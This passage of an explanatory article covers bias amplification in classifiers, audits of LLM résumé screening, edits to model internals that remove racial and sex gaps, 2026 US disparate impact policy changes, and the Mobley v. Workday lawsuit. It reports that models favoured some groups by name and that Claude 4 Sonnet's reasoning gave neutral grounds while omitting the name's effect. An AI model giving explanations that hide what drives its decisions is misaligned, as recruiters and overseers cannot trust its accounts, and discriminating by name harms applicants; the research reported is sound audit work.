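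They also found an avoidable kind, which they demonstrated on simulated data where both categories were equally common. One feature pointed strongly to "yes" and another strongly to "no". Many weak features, each noisy and barely informative, also pointed to "yes". An ideal rule would give each weak feature a tiny weight and predict "yes" half the time. Models trained by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights in small steps, gave the weak features so much weight that together they outweighed the evidence for "no". The error grew with the number of weak features and shrank as the training data increased from 100 to 1,000 examples.

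In a version with 1,000 weak features, the model was 74.9% accurate and predicted "yes" 24.1 percentage points too often. These figures imply that it wrongly predicted "yes" in about 24.6% of all cases and "no" in only 0.5%. It misclassified almost half of the true "no" cases, even though "yes" was no more common than "no" in the data.

The main remedy ranks features by their influence on the output and keeps only those that push it most strongly in each direction. A search finds the number to keep that minimizes amplification without reducing accuracy on the training data. For image models, the method treats the last layer as a weighted sum, as in the medical study.

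| Data | Amplification before and after | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Prostate | 47.3 → 10.0 points | 52.7% → 90.2% |
| Smokers | 47.4 → 8.0 points | 50.0% → 59.0% |
| Photographs of faces, label "attractive" | 7.7 → 0.2 points | 79.6% → 79.9% |
| Colon | 23.1 → 22.6 points | 58.5% → 58.7% |
| Simulated | 24.1 → 23.6 points | 74.9% → 74.8% |

The result for faces is the most impressive because that model already worked, whereas the original prostate model put nearly everyone in one category. Oddly, the remedy did almost nothing for the simulated data, which the researchers had built to show the problem. A standard penalty that sets many weights to zero cut the amplification there to 5.7 points but also reduced accuracy, and it made the colon model worse. Weak features are therefore a proven cause of amplification in the simulation but only a likely one in the real data.

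Amplification is a bias measured against the true frequency of a category. It does not always produce a gap between groups, but it does if the overused features are more common in one group. For that case, *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024) derives a simplified model's errors on each of two groups from their shares of the data, how their features vary and the strength of the penalty on large weights. The theory suggests that a well-chosen penalty or training time may avoid amplification. This fits the earlier finding that the excess weight on weak features fades as a model approaches the ideal rule.

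### From single words to whole résumés

Words are easier to examine than pixels because an analyst can read them. In *Attributing Fair Decisions with Attention Interventions*, Mehrabi, Gupta and colleagues (2021) trace a gap between groups to particular words using attention weights, which set how much each word counts in the model's summary of a text. They set one word's weight to zero, rerun the model, and record the change in the gap and in accuracy. If the gap shrinks a lot and accuracy barely drops, they reduce that word's weight. They applied the method to short biographies of nurses and dentists, where earlier research had linked "she" to nurse and "he" to dentist.

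This works best in a small model that uses attention once. Large language models mix information between words at every layer, so the effect of "she" spreads to the words around it. Other words can also give the model the same information, just as Rotterdam's 20 inputs about language could replace one another. For large models, researchers more often change the input and compare the answers.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested models that decide whom to interview. The design goes back to Bertrand and Mullainathan, who sent US employers fictitious résumés under different names in the early 2000s and found that white-sounding names got about 50% more callbacks. Karvonen and Marks used 111 real IT résumés, changed the names to signal a Black or white, female or male applicant, and asked each model for a yes or no.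 Every prompt also contained one of four instructions not to discriminate.

When the prompt contained only a résumé and a short instruction, the gaps were close to zero, as earlier studies had found. The researchers then made the prompt more realistic by adding a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. When the details came from Meta's page, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 percentage points. The gap in Mistral Small, an open model, rose from 2 points to 11. The largest average gap in any setting was 12 points, and some combinations of model and instruction reached 15.

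Every gap favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men, and the gaps by sex were generally smaller. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the racial gap in the Meta setting, but the gap returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

Because only the name changed, the test shows that the models' output depends on race and sex, even without data on who would have done the job well. It cannot show how large the gap would be at a real employer, because most of the prompts had no job description, all these résumés came from one field, and developers have since replaced the commercial models.

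### Reasons that never mention race or sex

A recruiter may not be able to detect such a gap by reading a model's explanation. In settings where the decisions clearly differed by group, Karvonen and Marks searched the written reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it. They found no mention of race or sex as a reason.

They also looked at Claude 4 Sonnet, which was trained to reason step by step, in a setting where its interview rate was 10 to 11 points higher for Black and female applicants. For 63 résumés, the decision changed when the name did. Even for these résumés, its reasoning contained no mention of the name's effect, only neutral-sounding grounds for both decisions. A single explanation of this kind can look sensible, so the problem becomes visible only when somebody compares it with the explanation for the same résumé under another name.

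Removing names does not solve the problem either. In another test, the researchers left the résumés anonymous but added membership of a college's alumni technology network. They used Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, to indicate Black applicants, and Georgetown and Emory to indicate white ones. The models favoured the applicants from Howard and Morehouse. College can also signal prestige or region, so this result alone doesn't prove that the models inferred race.

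### Editing the internal features

To remove the gap, Karvonen and Marks edited the internal features of four open models. They took a separate set of invented decision scenarios and, at each layer, averaged the internal features over texts about Black people and over texts about white people. The difference between the two averages, after rescaling, gives a direction u, which is a particular mixture of all the internal features. Sex gets its own direction. The edit to the list of internal features v is

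v′ = v − (v·u − b) u,

where v·u measures how far v lies along the direction and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If texts about white people average 3 on this measure and texts about Black people average −1, b is 1. An applicant who measures 2.6 gets 1 after the edit, and so does everyone else. The rest of v stays the same.

The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every setting, and usually to below 1. Average acceptance rates in the simple setting changed by at most 1.8 points. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, three models lost about 1 point or less, and Gemma-3 12B lost 3.7.

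The same edit shrank the gap between colleges, although the researchers had found the directions in texts that stated or implied race in other ways. This is their best evidence that the models had inferred race from the college. Changing only the inputs had revealed the gap, but editing the internal features also pointed to its cause. Such an edit requires access to the model's internals, so an employer that rents a commercial model has to rely on the model's developer.

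### Disagreement over which group benefits

Other experiments found smaller gaps or gaps in another direction. An and colleagues (2025) ran a large study that included job descriptions and locations. Models scored women higher but Black men lower, and Karvonen and Marks put the gaps at only 1 to 2 points. The JobFair benchmark showed a gap against men. In Wilson and Caliskan (2024), by contrast, models favoured white-associated names in 85% of tests and women's names in only 11%.

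The type of model may explain part of the disagreement. Wilson and Caliskan tested models that convert a résumé and a job advertisement into lists of numbers and rank applicants by how close the two lists are. These models receive no instruction to be fair, whereas the chat models that favoured Black and female applicants were told to be fair in every prompt and may have overcorrected. But the same instructions produced almost no gap in the simple setting, so they cannot be the whole explanation.

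Karvonen and Marks suspected that the language about diversity on Meta's careers page was causing the gaps, but gaps of similar size remained after they removed it. The direction of a gap therefore seems to depend on the model, the task and the wording together, so an employer cannot infer it from somebody else's audit.

### US disparate impact law in late 2026

Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers from treating applicants differently because of race or sex, and it protects white and male applicants too. An experiment that changes only the applicant's name is directly relevant to that rule. Title VII also covers disparate impact, the American counterpart of the indirect discrimination for which the Dutch government apologised to students.

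*DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) describes the three stages that a disparate impact claim has traditionally had. The applicants first show a significant statistical gap and the specific policy that caused it. The employer can then answer that the policy serves a legitimate business purpose. The applicants can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

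On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department published an opinion that the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, are unconstitutional. It said the guidelines pressured employers into racial discrimination by making them liable for unequal outcomes regardless of their likely intent. Knappenberger reports that the opinion would make each stage harder for applicants. An employer would need to show only that a practice is rational or helpful for a valid purpose. Applicants would have to prove that the practice itself caused the gap, rather than outside factors or other practices. Any alternative they proposed would have to serve the employer equally well.

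The opinion does not change the statute or bind courts, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out. Private and state-law claims also remain available, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). But federal enforcement is shrinking. By the autumn, the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. On 8 December it voted 2–1 to rescind the guidelines' selection standards, including the four-fifths rule, while liability under Title VII stayed in place, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*.

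The four-fifths rule is a rough test that treats a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. If a model selected 62% of Black applicants and 50% of white applicants for interviews, and their résumés differed only in the names, the ratio would be 0.81 and the employer would pass despite the 12-point gap.

The EEOC also voted that day to stop requiring large companies to report their workers' race, ethnicity and sex each year, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). The agency had used those reports to look for signs of discrimination, and it will now have less data for finding the gaps that a discrimination claim starts from.

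### Mobley v. Workday

The leading American case on screening software began in 2023, when Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the software company Workday (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). Mobley alleges that Workday's tools blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, 2026). In June 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the discrimination claims (Sellers, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, 2026). The case tests whether a company that only supplies the software can be liable, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

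The immediate dispute is whether applicants can sue together. In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed a collective claim for age discrimination, and more than 15,000 people have joined it. The plaintiffs also want nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed those classes on 10 November 2026 and asked the judge to break up the age collective, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The hearing is due on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet ruled on whether the tools discriminate.

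The claim concerns three tools. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday argues that two different companies built the tools on different data, that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them, and that employers make the decisions. It also argues that there is no evidence the tools scored most of the people in the collective.

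Besides a gap in who gets hired, the plaintiffs therefore need records showing which applicants a tool scored, and evidence that its scores, rather than a recruiter's separate judgment, led to the rejections. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation and did not analyse age, because the data the parties exchanged do not include it. Applicants' ages may be recoverable from graduation years, but only as estimates, much as journalists used surnames to guess students' origin at DUO.

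Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had switched on a challenged tool and at nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the tools had no effect, because people who join such a lawsuit have mostly been turned down, and their accounts would look alike even if a tool had doubled the rejection rate. A better comparison would use all applicants and check, for instance, whether the gap in rejection rates between older and younger applicants at the same employer changed when it switched a tool on.

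An expert with a working copy of the tools could also run the same résumés with different names or graduation years, using each employer's settings, to see whether a tool's score depends on a signal of race or age. The expert could then remove or edit that signal and measure how well the tool still matched people to jobs, which would provide evidence about a less discriminatory alternative. Neither test would show how often recruiters followed the scores, so the plaintiffs would still need the employers' records of who saw the scores and which applicants they rejected.
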